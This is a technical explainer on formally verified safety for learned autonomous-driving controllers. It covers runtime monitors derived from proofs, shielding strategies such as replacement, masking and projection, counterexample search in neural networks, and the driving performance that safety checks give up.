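Reachable sets alone could not cover a whole trip because they grow too quickly. With an acceleration limit of 11.5 m/s², another car's predicted position is uncertain by 23 metres in each direction after two seconds and by 92 metres after four. The guarantee for unlimited time therefore comes from the induction argument and the safe final states.

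Computation time is a practical problem. Wang and Althoff's safety layer was meant to produce a new plan every 400 milliseconds, but it took 473 milliseconds on average on a server processor. Predicting the other road users took 185 milliseconds of this, and the researchers expect faster code to help. Pek, a robotics researcher at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology, notes that earlier methods were too slow for planners that update at least 20 times a second. A late result need not be dangerous, because the car can follow its stored fallback manoeuvre. Engineers can also reserve time for the computation and start each plan from all the states the car could be in when the computation finishes. But if the program is often late, the car will often drive the fallback manoeuvre.

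It is less clear which approach is tighter. *Slow Down, Move Over* proves that no shorter distance is safe within its model. Reachability programs reject some safe actions because they enclose the motion in simple shapes, enlarge obstacles and consider only certain manoeuvres. Kochdumper and colleagues point out that these errors can be made as small as desired with more computation. Wang and Althoff also simplify the set of safe final states to speed up planning, keeping about 92 per cent of its area on average. However, their program can use the measured speeds, the road layout and the rules that apply at that moment, whereas a theorem has to hold for every situation its model allows.

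At the start of 16.5 per cent of the recorded motorway scenarios, Wang and Althoff's program could not find a safe plan for the ego car's speed and distance. Some of the original drivers may have been following too closely, or the approximations may have excluded safe plans. In either case, the induction argument cannot begin, and the researchers left these scenarios out when they trained their controller.

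Reachability analysis and theorem proving can also support each other. Wang and Althoff's plans end at a safe following distance, and Loos and colleagues used a theorem prover to show that a very similar distance is enough for safety on a straight road. Reachability analysis can therefore handle lane changes and surrounding traffic until the plan ends, and a theorem can cover what happens afterwards.

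## How is a learned controller held to the proved model while it drives?

The highway theorem is about a short program that can pick any acceleration that passes a safety test, and the neural network that drives the car does not appear in it. Engineers could translate the controller's code into differential dynamic logic and prove the translation safe, but Prebet and colleagues point out that such translations only work for particular programming languages and that each controller needs its own interactive proof. The alternative is to treat the controller as a black box and check each of its actions against the model while the car drives.

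### From a control envelope to a formula

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, developed a method for deriving this check from the model as a formula that compares the state just before a decision with the state just after it. If the formula is true, the controller in the model could have made the same change, so the safety theorem covers it.

The toy car that sets its own velocity shows how this works. Its control envelope is `v := *; ?(p + T·v > 0)`, and a plus sign marks the values after the decision. ModelPlex turns the envelope into

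*p*⁺ = *p* ∧ *p* + *Tv*⁺ > 0 ∧ *t*⁺ = 0.

The decision must leave the position *p* unchanged, because a controller can choose a velocity but cannot move the car instantly. The new velocity must keep the car at a positive position for the next *T* seconds. The clock *t* must restart at zero, so that the *T* seconds count from this decision.

The car's computer only has to insert numbers into the formula. ModelPlex derives the formula with the proof rules of the logic, which also produces a proof that the check is correct. Some derivation steps can make the formula stricter than the envelope. According to Fulton and Platzer, the monitor may then raise false alarms, but it never accepts an action that the theorem does not cover.

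A formula of this kind is a *controller monitor*. ModelPlex can also produce a *model monitor*, which checks the motion that follows. For example, if a car accelerates at *A* for *t* seconds, its speed must rise by *At* and its position by *vt* + *At*²/2. Any other result means the car or the road is not behaving as the proof assumes.

### From three outputs to an acceleration

The highway model chooses an acceleration, but the network of Prebet and colleagues produces three numbers, one each for braking, holding speed ("idle") and accelerating. The largest number decides, and a tie goes to the lower speed. Prebet and colleagues therefore wrote a second model of the controller, which translates the outputs:

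| Largest output | Acceleration in the model |
|---|---|
| Brake | Any braking rate between *b* and *B* |
| Idle | Zero |
| Accelerate | Any value between a guaranteed minimum and *A* |

The model lets the three network outputs take any value (`y₁ := *; y₂ := *; y₃ := *`), so it covers every network with three outputs, even an untrained one. It then keeps only the runs in which the resulting acceleration is either the fallback manoeuvre or safe under the conditions of the original proof.

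The next step is to prove that the new model refines the old one, so that the safety proof carries over. KeYmaera X checks the refinement in about seven seconds and then the safety theorem for the new model in just over one second.

When a car is following another and is still within the invariant, the monitor always allows braking, but it allows holding speed or accelerating only if the gap exceeds a minimum set for that action. In the earlier example of two cars at 30 m/s, where the ego car decides once a second and can rely on braking at only 5 m/s², the gap must exceed 68.75 metres to hold speed and 103.75 metres to accelerate at 5 m/s².

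These rules work only if the controller's outputs are correctly translated into accelerations. In the default setting of highway-env, the simulator used for training, the "brake" output lowers a target speed by 5 m/s, and a separate routine adjusts the car's speed towards that target. If the car is travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, "brake" sets the target to 15 m/s and the car speeds up. A monitor that always allows braking would allow this. Prebet and colleagues noticed the mismatch and trained a new network whose outputs set the acceleration directly.

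### What to do when an action fails the check

Krasowski and colleagues sort the possible responses to a failed check into replacement, masking and projection. Suppose the gap in the example is 80 metres, and the network assigns a probability of 0.6 to accelerating, 0.3 to holding speed and 0.1 to braking. Its most probable action, accelerating at 5 m/s², fails the check.

**Replacement** hands the decision to a fallback:

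```
a := the network's preferred action
if a passes the check, carry out a
otherwise, carry out the fallback's action
```

The car brakes, say at 5 m/s². In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) built a tool chain that produces such a system from a proved model, and they tested the result on robots. A monitor that is mathematically correct can still fail on a computer, which rounds numbers and runs machine code. *VeriPhy* therefore extends the proof to the machine arithmetic and the compiled program, and adds monitors that check whether the physical surroundings fit the model. Prebet and colleagues used the same replacement rule in their experiments, but programmed it in Python without these guarantees.

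**Masking** removes the forbidden actions and lets the network choose among the rest:

```
safe := all actions that pass the check
carry out the action in safe that the network rates highest
```

The car holds its speed. Fulton and Platzer's version, Justified Speculative Control, applies this restriction only while the model monitor detects no mismatch between the observed motion and the model. If the network samples its actions from their probabilities, as many do during training, masking rescales the probabilities of the remaining actions to sum to 1. The probability of holding speed rises from 0.3 to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, and that of braking rises from 0.1 to 0.25.

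The check can also come after the network proposes actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), the network outputs a ranked list of actions and the shield takes the first safe one. If the list contains every action, the result is the same as with masking. If no action on the list is safe, the shield picks a safe action that isn't on it.

**Projection** changes the proposed action as little as possible:

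```
a := the network's proposed acceleration
if a passes the check, carry out a
otherwise, carry out the safe acceleration closest to a
```

This requires a measure of distance between actions. Accelerations have an obvious one, but a set of separate commands may not. Suppose the car in the example can carry out any acceleration. The safety condition for a gap of 80 metres is

90 + (*a*/5 + 1)(30 + *a*/2) + 5 < 80 + 56.25,

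which holds for accelerations *a* from −5 up to about 1.68 m/s². Harder braking is safe too, so the car accelerates at 1.68 m/s².

The table compares the three responses. The last column gives the distance left between the two cars once both have stopped, assuming the lead car brakes at 8 m/s² right after the decision and the ego car brakes at 5 m/s² from the next decision onwards.

| Response | Acceleration (m/s²) | Speed after 1 s (m/s) | Distance left (m) |
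|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement by the fallback | −5 | 25 | 41.25 |
| Best-rated safe action | 0 | 30 | 11.25 |
| Nearest safe action | 1.68 | 31.68 | 0.05 |

Masking, projection and replacement are all safe in the model, but they make the car drive differently. Suppose the lead car stays at 30 m/s and the network outputs full acceleration every second. With masking, the car keeps its speed and its gap. With projection, it speeds up slightly and then has to brake slightly. With replacement, it brakes to 25 m/s, the network's next action passes the check, the car accelerates back to 30 m/s, and the action after that fails, so the car alternates between braking and accelerating. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, warn of such oscillations when a shield intervenes only at the last moment.

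Prebet and colleagues found a similar difference in their experiments. The car held its speed in 6.3 per cent of time steps with Justified Speculative Control, but never with the replacement rule. Under the replacement rule, the car holds its speed only if the network rates that action highest and the action passes the check. The difference probably arises because, under Justified Speculative Control, the car also holds its speed when that is the network's second choice, behind an acceleration that fails the check.

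Masking a short list of commands takes little computation because the monitor has to check only three actions. If each check takes longer or there are many possible actions, there may not be enough time to compute the whole safe set. Krasowski and colleagues note that a fail-safe controller is then the only practical response.

### Running the check during training

A monitor can also protect the car while the network is learning. Fulton and Platzer proved that every state the car visits during training is safe if the car starts in a state the theorem covers and its surroundings behave as the model allows. The proof makes no assumption about the learning algorithm, so it covers a network that starts by choosing actions at random. Training on a real road would require some protection of this kind.

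The check also changes what the network learns. Suppose it proposes accelerating, the monitor rejects this and the car brakes instead. The reward that follows belongs to the braking, but the network chose to accelerate. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to record the event:

| Record | Action the network learns about | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Accelerate | Reward for what the car did |
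| Proposal with penalty | Accelerate | The same reward minus a penalty |
| Executed action | Brake | Reward for what the car did |
| Both | One record of each of the previous two kinds | As above |

If only the network's proposed action is recorded, the network may learn that accelerating is a good choice here, because the car braked instead and earned a decent reward. Recording the executed action gives the network correct information about braking, but some algorithms learn properly only from actions that their current policy chose. In tests on a simulated quadrotor, Krasowski and colleagues found that recording the proposal with a penalty led to the fewest interventions with both replacement and projection, and to the highest reward.

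The response to a failed check also affects which actions the network tries. With a fixed fallback, it gets a lot of experience with full braking. With projection, it gets experience at the edge of the safe set, because projection moves every rejected action there. Masking keeps the network's relative preferences among the safe actions. In Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action, masking also corrects the estimates. The value of the next state then depends on the best action the car is allowed to take there, so the estimates don't include rewards for accelerating where the monitor forbids it.

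A controller trained under a monitor still needs the monitor after training. Alshiekh and colleagues explain that a penalty discourages unsafe actions but does not guarantee that the final policy avoids them. Without a penalty, the best policy may even include unsafe proposals, because the shield replaces each one with a safe action. In an extreme example, the pendulum networks of Phan and colleagues learned only from replaced actions and failed in every run without the fallback. Fulton and Platzer's guarantee for a policy used after training also requires a fallback known to be safe.

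### A usable envelope contains a fallback

A controller held to a proved model still has a hand-built fallback, like that of the Simplex architecture, because any envelope that a car can use contains one.

Suppose the envelope allows at least one action in every state of its invariant, and every allowed action leads back into the invariant. Choosing one allowed action for each state then gives a controller that keeps the car in the invariant for as long as it drives, which is what Simplex requires of a fallback.

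The construction also works in the other direction. Take a fallback *β* and its set *R* of recoverable states, and let *f*(*s*, *a*) again be the state that follows when the car takes action *a* in state *s*. For each *s* in *R*, define

*A*(*s*) = { *a* : *f*(*s*, *a*) ∈ *R* }.

This set always contains the fallback's action *β*(*s*), and every action in it leads back into *R*. It is therefore a control envelope, the one a Simplex decision module already enforces when it tests whether the next state is recoverable. The slides for an earlier talk, *ModelPlex* by Mitsch and Platzer (2014), include the heading "Simplex for Hybrid System Models".

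The argument holds only if the envelope always contains at least one action. A safety theorem can hold for a model that runs out of permitted actions, but a real car keeps moving when that happens. The algorithm for Justified Speculative Control therefore assumes that some action always passes the check, and Fulton and Platzer remark that models without this property are "often broken". Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields always leave the controller an action. They treat driving as a game in which the surroundings move, the controller responds, and the controller loses if it ever enters an unsafe state. The shield allows only actions that lead to states from which the controller can still win, and each of those states offers another such action.

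The driving models include a fallback. In the general highway model, it is a separate branch that brakes when the chosen acceleration fails the test. The network's version drops that branch and makes braking an option that always passes. Fulton and Platzer's cruise control model offers three choices, and the only one without a test is to accelerate away from the car ahead, relative to that car's motion. Projection methods that plan several steps ahead keep the previous safe plan as their fallback.

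Both remedies have a fallback, but they differ in how many other actions they allow and in what chooses among them.

The size of the allowed set can vary a lot even when the fallback is the same. At the 80-metre gap, the rule of Loos and colleagues makes the car brake at between 5 and 8 m/s², which is less than a quarter of the range from full braking to full acceleration. The later highway rule allows everything from full braking to an acceleration of 1.68 m/s², about three quarters of the range. Both rules rely on the same brakes, but the older one always reserves room for full acceleration.

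A better fallback can also enlarge the recoverable set. If a car's fallback can only brake, the set excludes every state in which the car would have to swerve. A set computed from everything the car can do includes those states. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield forbids an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model, so no shield built on the same model could safely allow more actions.

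Replacement uses a fallback written by engineers, masking lets the network choose among the safe actions, and projection takes the safe action closest to the one the network proposed. Jin and colleagues object that fixed fallbacks and randomly chosen safe actions ignore how the trip will continue. Their shield checks the network's plan several steps ahead. If the plan would become unsafe within those steps, the program simulates possible continuations with the shield switched on, updates a temporary copy of the network's estimates of future reward, and uses that copy to choose an action. The safety check still applies to the chosen action. They tested this only on grid worlds, in which a robot moves from square to square, so it is not yet evidence about driving.

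### Objections to this argument

Even when a safe action exists, a simple program may not be able to find it. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a controller must keep a 100-litre water tank from overflowing or running dry, and each setting of the inlet valve has to last at least three seconds. Up to 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and there may be no outflow. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, but forces it open when the tank is nearly empty. No single action is always safe, so the fallback has to be a strategy that chooses actions according to the state of the tank. Driving on a motorway with traffic in several lanes is more like this than like a case where the car can always brake safely.

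A hand-built fallback can also run on isolated hardware, so it can apply the brakes when the network's computer crashes. By this argument, engineers could build a fallback from the envelope, but they would still need a program that selects an action from the mathematical set and carries it out in time.

A second limit is that the envelope a Simplex system enforces may not be proved. Jäger and colleagues estimated their delivery robot's recoverable region from simulations, and the robot strayed further from its path than that region should have allowed. The same decision rule gives much stronger assurance when a theorem supports the region.

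The argument covers only guarantees that exclude unsafe actions altogether. Some shields instead allow an action if its estimated risk stays below a threshold. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes such a shield, which classes a state as "dangerous" if every available action is too risky but nothing has gone wrong yet. For example, if the threshold is 1 per cent and the safest action, full braking, carries a 3 per cent risk of a crash, no action passes. The car can reach such a state because the shield allowed small risks earlier. Engineers then have to specify separately what the car should do, such as brake. In a dangerous state, this shield allows only the least risky action, even though that action fails the threshold check.

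## Can the neural network be proved safe before it drives?

A runtime monitor catches a network's unsafe choices while the car drives. If engineers can prove beforehand that the network never makes an unsafe choice, the car can drive without the monitor. Researchers have come close to proving this for a small cruise control network that follows a lead car moving at constant speed. Two networks trained for the highway scene failed the same kind of check.

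### Searching for one bad decision

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, introduced the method, called VerSAILLE. It uses two formulas from an existing safety proof: the invariant and the controller monitor that ModelPlex derives from the control envelope. A verification program then searches for a state in which

invariant ∧ ¬monitor

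is true for the network's own output. Such a state is a counterexample, because the car could be there and the network would choose a forbidden action. If the program establishes that no counterexample exists, the network is safe in the model.

In the earlier example of two cars at 30 m/s, the network must brake at every gap between 38.75 and 68.75 metres. If its output at 60 metres is to hold speed, that state is a counterexample. The program has to cover every combination of gap and speeds, and there are too many to test one at a time.

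The toy car that sets its own velocity shows how a program can check infinitely many states. With one second between decisions, a car at a positive position *p* must choose a velocity *v* for which *p* + *v* > 0. Suppose a network with a single neuron computes

*v* = −max(0, 1.1*p* − 0.5).

The neuron is a *ReLU*, which passes on a positive value and otherwise outputs zero. The program has two cases to check:

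- If the neuron outputs zero, then *v* = 0 and *p* + *v* = *p*, which is positive.
- If the neuron is active, then *p* + *v* = 0.5 − 0.1*p*, which is positive only for *p* < 5.

Every position of 5 metres or more is a counterexample, yet a thousand test runs starting between 1 and 4 metres would all succeed. If we replace 1.1 with 0.9, the second case gives 0.5 + 0.1*p*, and the same two calculations prove the network safe at every positive position.

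### Why the result covers a trip of any length

The program checks only single decisions, but the guarantee covers the whole trip by the same induction as in the highway proof. Every decision the network makes while the car is in the invariant passes the monitor, so the car is still in the invariant at the next decision.

To make the argument rigorous, Teuber and colleagues describe the network as a hybrid program that produces the same outputs. They prove that this program refines the control envelope whenever the search finds no counterexample. The theorem prover never works through the network's parameters. Engineers need to prove the car's motion safe only once and repeat only the search after retraining the network.

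The guarantee holds only if the software around the network turns its outputs into the right accelerations. If engineers restrict the search to the range of values the network was trained on, for example gaps of up to 100 metres, the guarantee also holds only while the car stays within that range.

### Why larger networks take so much longer

Each ReLU neuron is either active or inactive, so a network with *N* neurons has up to 2^*N* combinations to check. That is about 4.3 billion for 32 neurons and a 155-digit number for 512 neurons. Most of these combinations never occur. For example, ten neurons in one layer would have 1,024 combinations, but if the network has a single input, each neuron switches at only one input value, so at most 11 combinations are possible. More inputs or layers can make more combinations possible. In the worst case, each additional neuron doubles the work, but the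 search is usually much faster.

Curved boundaries are a second difficulty. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, but standard network verifiers accept only linear conditions. NCubeV, the program that Teuber and colleagues wrote for these searches, works around this in four steps:

1. It encloses each curve between straight lines, which may add false counterexamples but cannot hide real ones.
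2. It divides the possible inputs into regions along these lines and the specification's other linear boundaries, so that it does not analyse the same part of the network's behaviour twice.
3. A standard verifier finds all regions that may contain a counterexample. Within each region, every neuron stays either active or inactive.
4. The network is a linear function within such a region, so an exact solver can test the original curved condition without handling the neurons, and NCubeV discards the false counterexamples.

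For one cruise control network with 256 neurons, the last step discarded between 1,306 and 5,658 regions, depending on how closely the straight lines followed the curves. NCubeV found that network unsafe in 87 seconds. Teuber and colleagues also gave the whole problem to six general-purpose solvers, and none produced an answer.

The largest networks in their study had 270 neurons and produced advice for pilots on avoiding another aircraft. When tested for an aircraft in level flight, two of the eight passed, taking about 20 minutes each. The other six failed, and listing all their counterexamples took 3.7 to 5.5 hours per network. In similar settings, earlier methods that guarantee safety for unlimited time had not handled networks with more than about 30 neurons. Some other verifiers handle networks with hundreds of thousands of neurons, but they check only a tiny part of the possible inputs,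 such as small changes to one image.

In 2025, Prebet and colleagues used NCubeV on a highway-driving network with 512 neurons. The search finished but found counterexamples, so it does not show how long a successful proof would take for a network of that size.

### A cruise controller that almost passed

The cruise control network with 256 neurons controlled a car following another car that moved at a constant speed. It produced unsafe actions for about 3 per cent of its inputs, and some of these led to crashes in simulation. Teuber and colleagues then trained it further, starting about 13 per cent of the new runs in the regions where NCubeV had found counterexamples.

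After two rounds of this, NCubeV certified the network everywhere except at distances below 0.08 (8 centimetres if the unit is metres). An emergency-braking fallback could cover the remaining cases. The final check took about two minutes, and its result holds for trips of any length.

The task was much easier than real driving. The network had only two inputs, the distance and the relative speed, and the lead car never braked. The model also allowed accelerations of up to 100, about ten times what an ordinary car can achieve if the unit is m/s². The experiment is good evidence that engineers can use counterexamples to repair a network, but it did not produce a controller that could be used on real roads.

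### Two highway networks that failed

On the highway, the lead car may brake at any moment. The first network that Prebet and colleagues trained for this scene had no crashes in 1,000 runs with the simulator's default traffic, but NCubeV found 14,917 counterexample regions. The researchers ran simulations from representative states in these regions and recorded 538 crashes in default traffic, all of which the ego car could have avoided by braking.

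The second network was made much smaller to speed up verification, and its training was changed. At least 80 per cent of the training runs started in the invariant, the car ahead had a 15 per cent chance of beginning an emergency stop in each control round, and the ego car could always brake at 5 m/s². The new network had no crashes in 1,000 runs behind a braking car, but it also failed verification.

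| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 2 layers of 256 | 2 layers of 16 |
| Cars covered by the check | 2 | 2 to 5 |
| Ego car's full braking | Varies within bounds | Always 5 m/s² |
| Counterexample regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Time for the search (hours) | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| Crashes found in default traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found behind a braking car | 3,593 | 8,713 |

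These figures do not show that the second network was worse, because its check covered more cars and assumed different brakes. Regions vary in size, so their number does not measure how much of the driving is unsafe. The crash counts are not crash rates, because the researchers started these runs in states where they knew the network would choose a forbidden action. A small share of the second network's crashes, 181 in default traffic and 40 behind a braking car, happened even when the ego car braked, and the simulator's coarse time steps explain these.

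A counterexample also does not always lead to a crash. When the network holds its speed at a gap of 60 metres, the cars do not collide if the lead car keeps driving or the network brakes soon enough at a later decision.

The second search took about half as long as the first, although its network had only a sixteenth as many neurons. The extra cars probably explain this, since each one adds inputs. The check also assumed that each additional car was faster than the car behind it, so a successful result would not have covered a queue in which the third car stops first.

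### Why training missed these cases

Prebet and colleagues give three reasons for the first network's failure. Cars in the training traffic rarely braked hard. The ego car always had full braking power, although the specification allows less. And the simulator probably started runs from only a small part of the possible states.

The crashes in default traffic support the third reason. The network crashed in none of the 1,000 ordinary runs, but it crashed 538 times when the runs started from states NCubeV had found. The other cars followed the same rules in both cases, so the starting states must have caused the difference.

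The changes for the second network addressed all three reasons but did not solve the problem. The simulator still generated the starting states, which may have covered the invariant unevenly. The emergency stops may also have come too early in each run. Each control round had a 15 per cent chance of an emergency stop, so the lead car drove normally for 20 rounds in only about 4 per cent of runs. The network therefore had little practice with a lead car that brakes late in a trip, when the gap depends mostly on the network's own earlier decisions.

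Rare states barely affect the average reward, but a verifier checks them like any other state. Teuber and colleagues saw the same effect in a network that steered a simulated airship around obstacles in gusty wind. The airship flew for 30,000 time steps without crashing, but verification found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the network's input space. A crash required a particular sequence of gusts that random wind almost never produced.

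### Proofs for a limited number of steps

Finite-horizon methods compute reachable sets for the network and the car together over a fixed number of steps. At each step, they bound the network's outputs for the current set of states and apply those bounds to a model of the car's motion to get the next set. If no set contains an unsafe state, the car is safe for that many steps.

A verification program overapproximates both the network's outputs and the car's motion at every step, and the errors carry over into the next step. Suppose a car is *x* metres from the centre of its lane, and the network moves it sideways by *u* = −0.5*x* in each step. The new position is 0.5*x*, so a car that starts within 1 metre of the centre is within 0.5 metres after one step. A simple program that bounds *u* separately from *x* uses only the ranges −1 to 1 for *x* and −0.5 to 0.5 for *u*, so it calculates that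 the car could be up to 1.5 metres from the centre. After five steps its bound is 7.6 metres, while the car is actually within about 3 centimetres. Better programs track part of the relationship between *x* and *u*, but their bounds also loosen over time.

Proving a network safe quickly becomes computationally demanding, as an early test on a small autonomous racing car shows. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) trained networks to steer an F1/10 car through corridors with right-angled turns, using distances measured by lidar. The car drove at up to about 2.4 m/s. A full lidar scan has 1,081 rays, but most of the networks used only 21.

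The program, Verisig, completed the check for seven of the twelve networks with 21 rays. It nearly completed the check for one of the two networks with 41 rays. The researchers had split the starting positions into 100 small intervals, and the checks on two of these did not finish within 24 hours. Verisig failed for both networks with 61 rays.

The networks took up only 5 to 12 per cent of the computing time in the completed checks. Most of the rest presumably went into modelling the car and its lidar. If the car's position is uncertain, a ray near a corner might hit either of two walls, and the program has to follow both possibilities. Rays almost parallel to a wall are also difficult, because a small turn of the car can change the measured distance a lot. If the wall is 1 metre away, turning the car by one degree changes the distance by 0.15 millimetres for a ray pointing straight at the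 wall, but can change it by 27 centimetres for a ray 75 degrees away from that direction.

Later work made verification part of the training. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) trains a network until a verifier can confirm that it is safe for one step, then two, and so on. The training penalises the network when the verifier's bounds reach an unsafe state, so the network learns behaviour that is both safe and easier to verify. States that come close to danger stay in the training data, because improving the network at step 40 might otherwise make it unsafe at step 10. If one network cannot cover all starting states, the method trains others for the rest.

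| Task | Verified steps, new method | Verified steps, five earlier methods | Average reward, new method | Average reward, earlier methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping to a lane | 80 | 7 to 8 | 214 | 326 to 383 |
| Avoiding five moving obstacles | 50 | 6 to 13 | 401 | 287 to 393 |

The obstacle task needed two networks. In tests from ten million sampled starting states, the new controllers had no safety violations over 500 steps, but the proof covers only the first 50 or 80 steps. The proof also relies on a second neural network that approximates the car's motion, so it may not hold for a real car if that approximation is wrong. The obstacles move at constant speeds, unlike the lead car in the highway model, which can brake at any time. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is weaker than a proof based on an invariant.

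Teuber and colleagues tried four finite-horizon programs on their repaired cruise control network. Only one reached a result, taking 711 seconds to show that the car was safe for 0.1 seconds, and only for 0.009 per cent of the states NCubeV had checked. They also used this program to test whether the network could ever take the car out of the invariant. Ruling that out would have guaranteed safety for unlimited time. The program could not represent the invariant's curved boundary, so they had to leave out the states closest to it, where mistakes are most likely. With one choice of settings, the program then also accepted the original network, which was known to crash.

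Finite-horizon methods have one clear advantage: they do not need an invariant. VerSAILLE can only check a network against an envelope that somebody has already proved safe, and the highway theorem covers two cars in one lane without steering. Wu and colleagues chose a limited number of steps because researchers have found invariants extremely hard to use for all but the simplest kinds of motion.

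## How much driving performance does each approach give up?

The measured loss in performance ranges from none to most of the distance driven. In ordinary highway traffic, checks derived from the proof by Prebet and colleagues reduced a learned controller's reward by between zero and 5 per cent. In 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, a shield based on reachable sets prevented every collision, and the car reached its destination slightly more often than without it. But a very cautious hand-written braking rule reduced the distance another learned controller drove by more than 90 per cent. The studies used different controllers, traffic and measures, so the approaches can't be ranked from these figures.

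### What to measure

Researchers use six main measures, and each can miss something important:

| Measure | What it shows | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The score that training tries to maximise | Whether safety or driving quality changed |
| Goal rate | The share of trips that reach their destination | How long the trips took |
| Speed, distance or travel time | How quickly the car makes progress | Unnecessary caution, if the car ahead sets the pace anyway |
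| Comfort | How hard and how abruptly the car accelerates and brakes | Whether the car gets anywhere |
| Intervention rate | The share of decisions that the safety check changes | How much each change matters |
| Computing time | Whether the check keeps up with the car | Rare slow cases, if only the average is known |

The intervention rate alone doesn't measure lost performance, because two shields can intervene equally often but change the commands by different amounts. Kochdumper and colleagues compared their shield with an earlier one on a simulated drone that flew through 100 tunnels full of obstacles. Both shields changed the learned controller's command in 5,078 of 5,760 time steps, or 88 per cent. The average change was 1.13 m/s with the newer shield and 1.22 m/s with the older one, so the newer shield stayed closer to the learned controller's commands.

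### Why reward can hide the cost

A reward that includes a crash penalty mixes safety and driving quality in one number. Let *p* be the share of runs that end in a crash, *G* the average reward of the crash-free runs and *C* the average reward of the runs that crash. Then

mean reward = (1 − *p*)*G* + *pC*.

Suppose one controller earns 20 points in a crash-free run and 5 in a run that crashes, and it crashes in 10 per cent of its runs. Its mean reward is 18.5. A slower controller that never crashes and earns 18.5 in every run has the same mean reward, even though it gives up 1.5 points of driving quality in crash-free runs to avoid crashes.

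The highway experiments of Prebet and colleagues have this problem in one of their two tests. They ran the network alone, with replacement (a fallback brakes whenever the network's choice fails the check) and with masking (the car carries out the safe action that the network rates highest). Each figure comes from 1,000 runs, and all runs started in states from which timely braking could prevent a crash. Prebet and colleagues presented the full results in June 2025:

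| Car ahead | Network alone | With replacement | With masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 17.63, no crashes | 16.72, no crashes | 17.63, no crashes |
| Emergency stop | 5.44, crashes in 99.6% of runs | 16.47, no crashes | 16.47, no crashes |

In the emergency-stop test, the network alone had only four crash-free runs. Even at 17.63 each, they would have added only 0.07 to the mean. Its score of 5.44 is therefore almost entirely *C*, the reward the car collected before it crashed, while the score of 16.47 with the checks is entirely *G*. The 11-point difference shows that the checks prevented crashes, but it doesn't measure how much driving performance they gave up.

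No controller crashed in ordinary traffic, so all three scores in that row are values of *G*. Masking did not measurably lower the score, but replacement lowered it by 0.91 points, or 5.2 per cent. That drop is unlikely to be due to chance, because the standard deviations between runs were only 0.21 for the network alone and 0.32 with replacement.

A 5 per cent loss of reward may correspond to a much larger loss of speed. With masking, the car received only 6.6 per cent less reward behind a car making an emergency stop than in ordinary traffic, even though it had to brake hard. The reward therefore seems to depend much more on avoiding a crash than on driving fast. Average speed would have been a more direct measure of the performance lost to replacement.

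### Why replacement and masking tied behind a braking car

Both methods scored 16.47, probably because the emergency stop left little room for their scores to differ. A car cannot drive further than the stopped car in front of it. The equal scores therefore don't show that a richer choice of safe actions brings no benefit.

In the earlier highway example, both cars travel at 30 m/s, and the ego car selects an action once a second and can brake at 5 m/s². Replacement and masking act differently only at gaps between 68.75 and 103.75 metres, where holding speed is safe but accelerating at 5 m/s² is not. Both methods brake at smaller gaps and let the network accelerate at larger ones.

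Suppose the gap is 100 metres, the network always selects acceleration, and the lead car brakes at 8 m/s² until it stops. With masking, the ego car holds its speed for two seconds and then brakes, stopping after 8 seconds and 150 metres. With replacement, it brakes for one second, accelerates for one second and then brakes to a standstill. It then has just enough room to creep forward, and it finally stops after 10 seconds, also having travelled 150 metres. The ride is rougher with replacement, but both cars score the same on a measure based on distance.

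If the lead car keeps driving at 30 m/s, the ego car holds a constant speed with masking but alternates between braking and accelerating with replacement. Its average speed is 30 m/s either way because it is following the lead car. On a long single-lane trip, the advantage of masking would therefore mainly be comfort, which average speed does not measure.

This helps to explain why the two methods differed in ordinary traffic. Masking may also have achieved its perfect score because Prebet and colleagues applied it only while the car was in a state that the proof covers. The simulator sometimes produced speeds outside the model's limits, and they had to widen the permitted range so that these speeds would not switch masking off. If the car left the covered states in some other way, the network drove unrestricted, which would keep its reward close to that of the network alone.

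Having more safe actions to choose from should matter most when those actions lead to different situations later. If the safety check rejects a car's first attempt to change lanes, a fallback that brakes may make the car miss the gap in the next lane, while a method that looks for the nearest safe manoeuvre may delay the lane change by only a second. The single-lane highway test includes no such decisions.

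### Retraining instead of protecting

Engineers could also train a better network and use it without interventions. Prebet and colleagues trained a second network in traffic with frequent emergency stops. Behind a braking car, it scored 16.08 and did not crash in 1,000 runs. That score is 2.4 per cent lower than the first network's with either check, even though the second network's car could always brake at 5 m/s² and the first network's car had only its weakest brakes.

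In this case, a network trained for ordinary traffic and then restricted by a check did slightly better in emergencies than a second network trained for them. The check also came with a proof, whereas the second network failed verification. However, the second network was much smaller, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retraining.

Training a network so that a program can verify it in advance may reduce driving performance more. The networks that Wu and colleagues trained for verification in 2024 earned at least a third less reward than earlier methods at lane keeping, but slightly more at avoiding moving obstacles, so the loss depends heavily on the task.

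### Traffic with several cars

The single-lane tests leave out most of what makes driving difficult. Kochdumper and colleagues used scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of motion-planning problems, in which a simulated BMW 320i has to reach a goal area among other vehicles. They trained a network without any protection and then tested it with and without their shield, which replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one. Their results date from 2022:

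| Controller | Collisions in 2,000 scenarios | Goals reached | Average computing time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 | 1,907 (95.35%) | – |
| With shield | 0 | 1,925 (96.25%) | 0.043 |
| With faster, more cautious shield | 0 | 1,924 (96.20%) | 0.035 |

The shield prevented 10 collisions, and the car reached 18 more goals. Even if all 10 trips with a prevented collision succeeded, at least eight of the extra successes must have come from trips that had failed without a crash. A safety check can therefore improve a trip as well as interrupt it. In one scenario, the car without the shield changed lanes too early and hit a lorry in the next lane, but with the shield it changed lanes slightly later and reached its goal.

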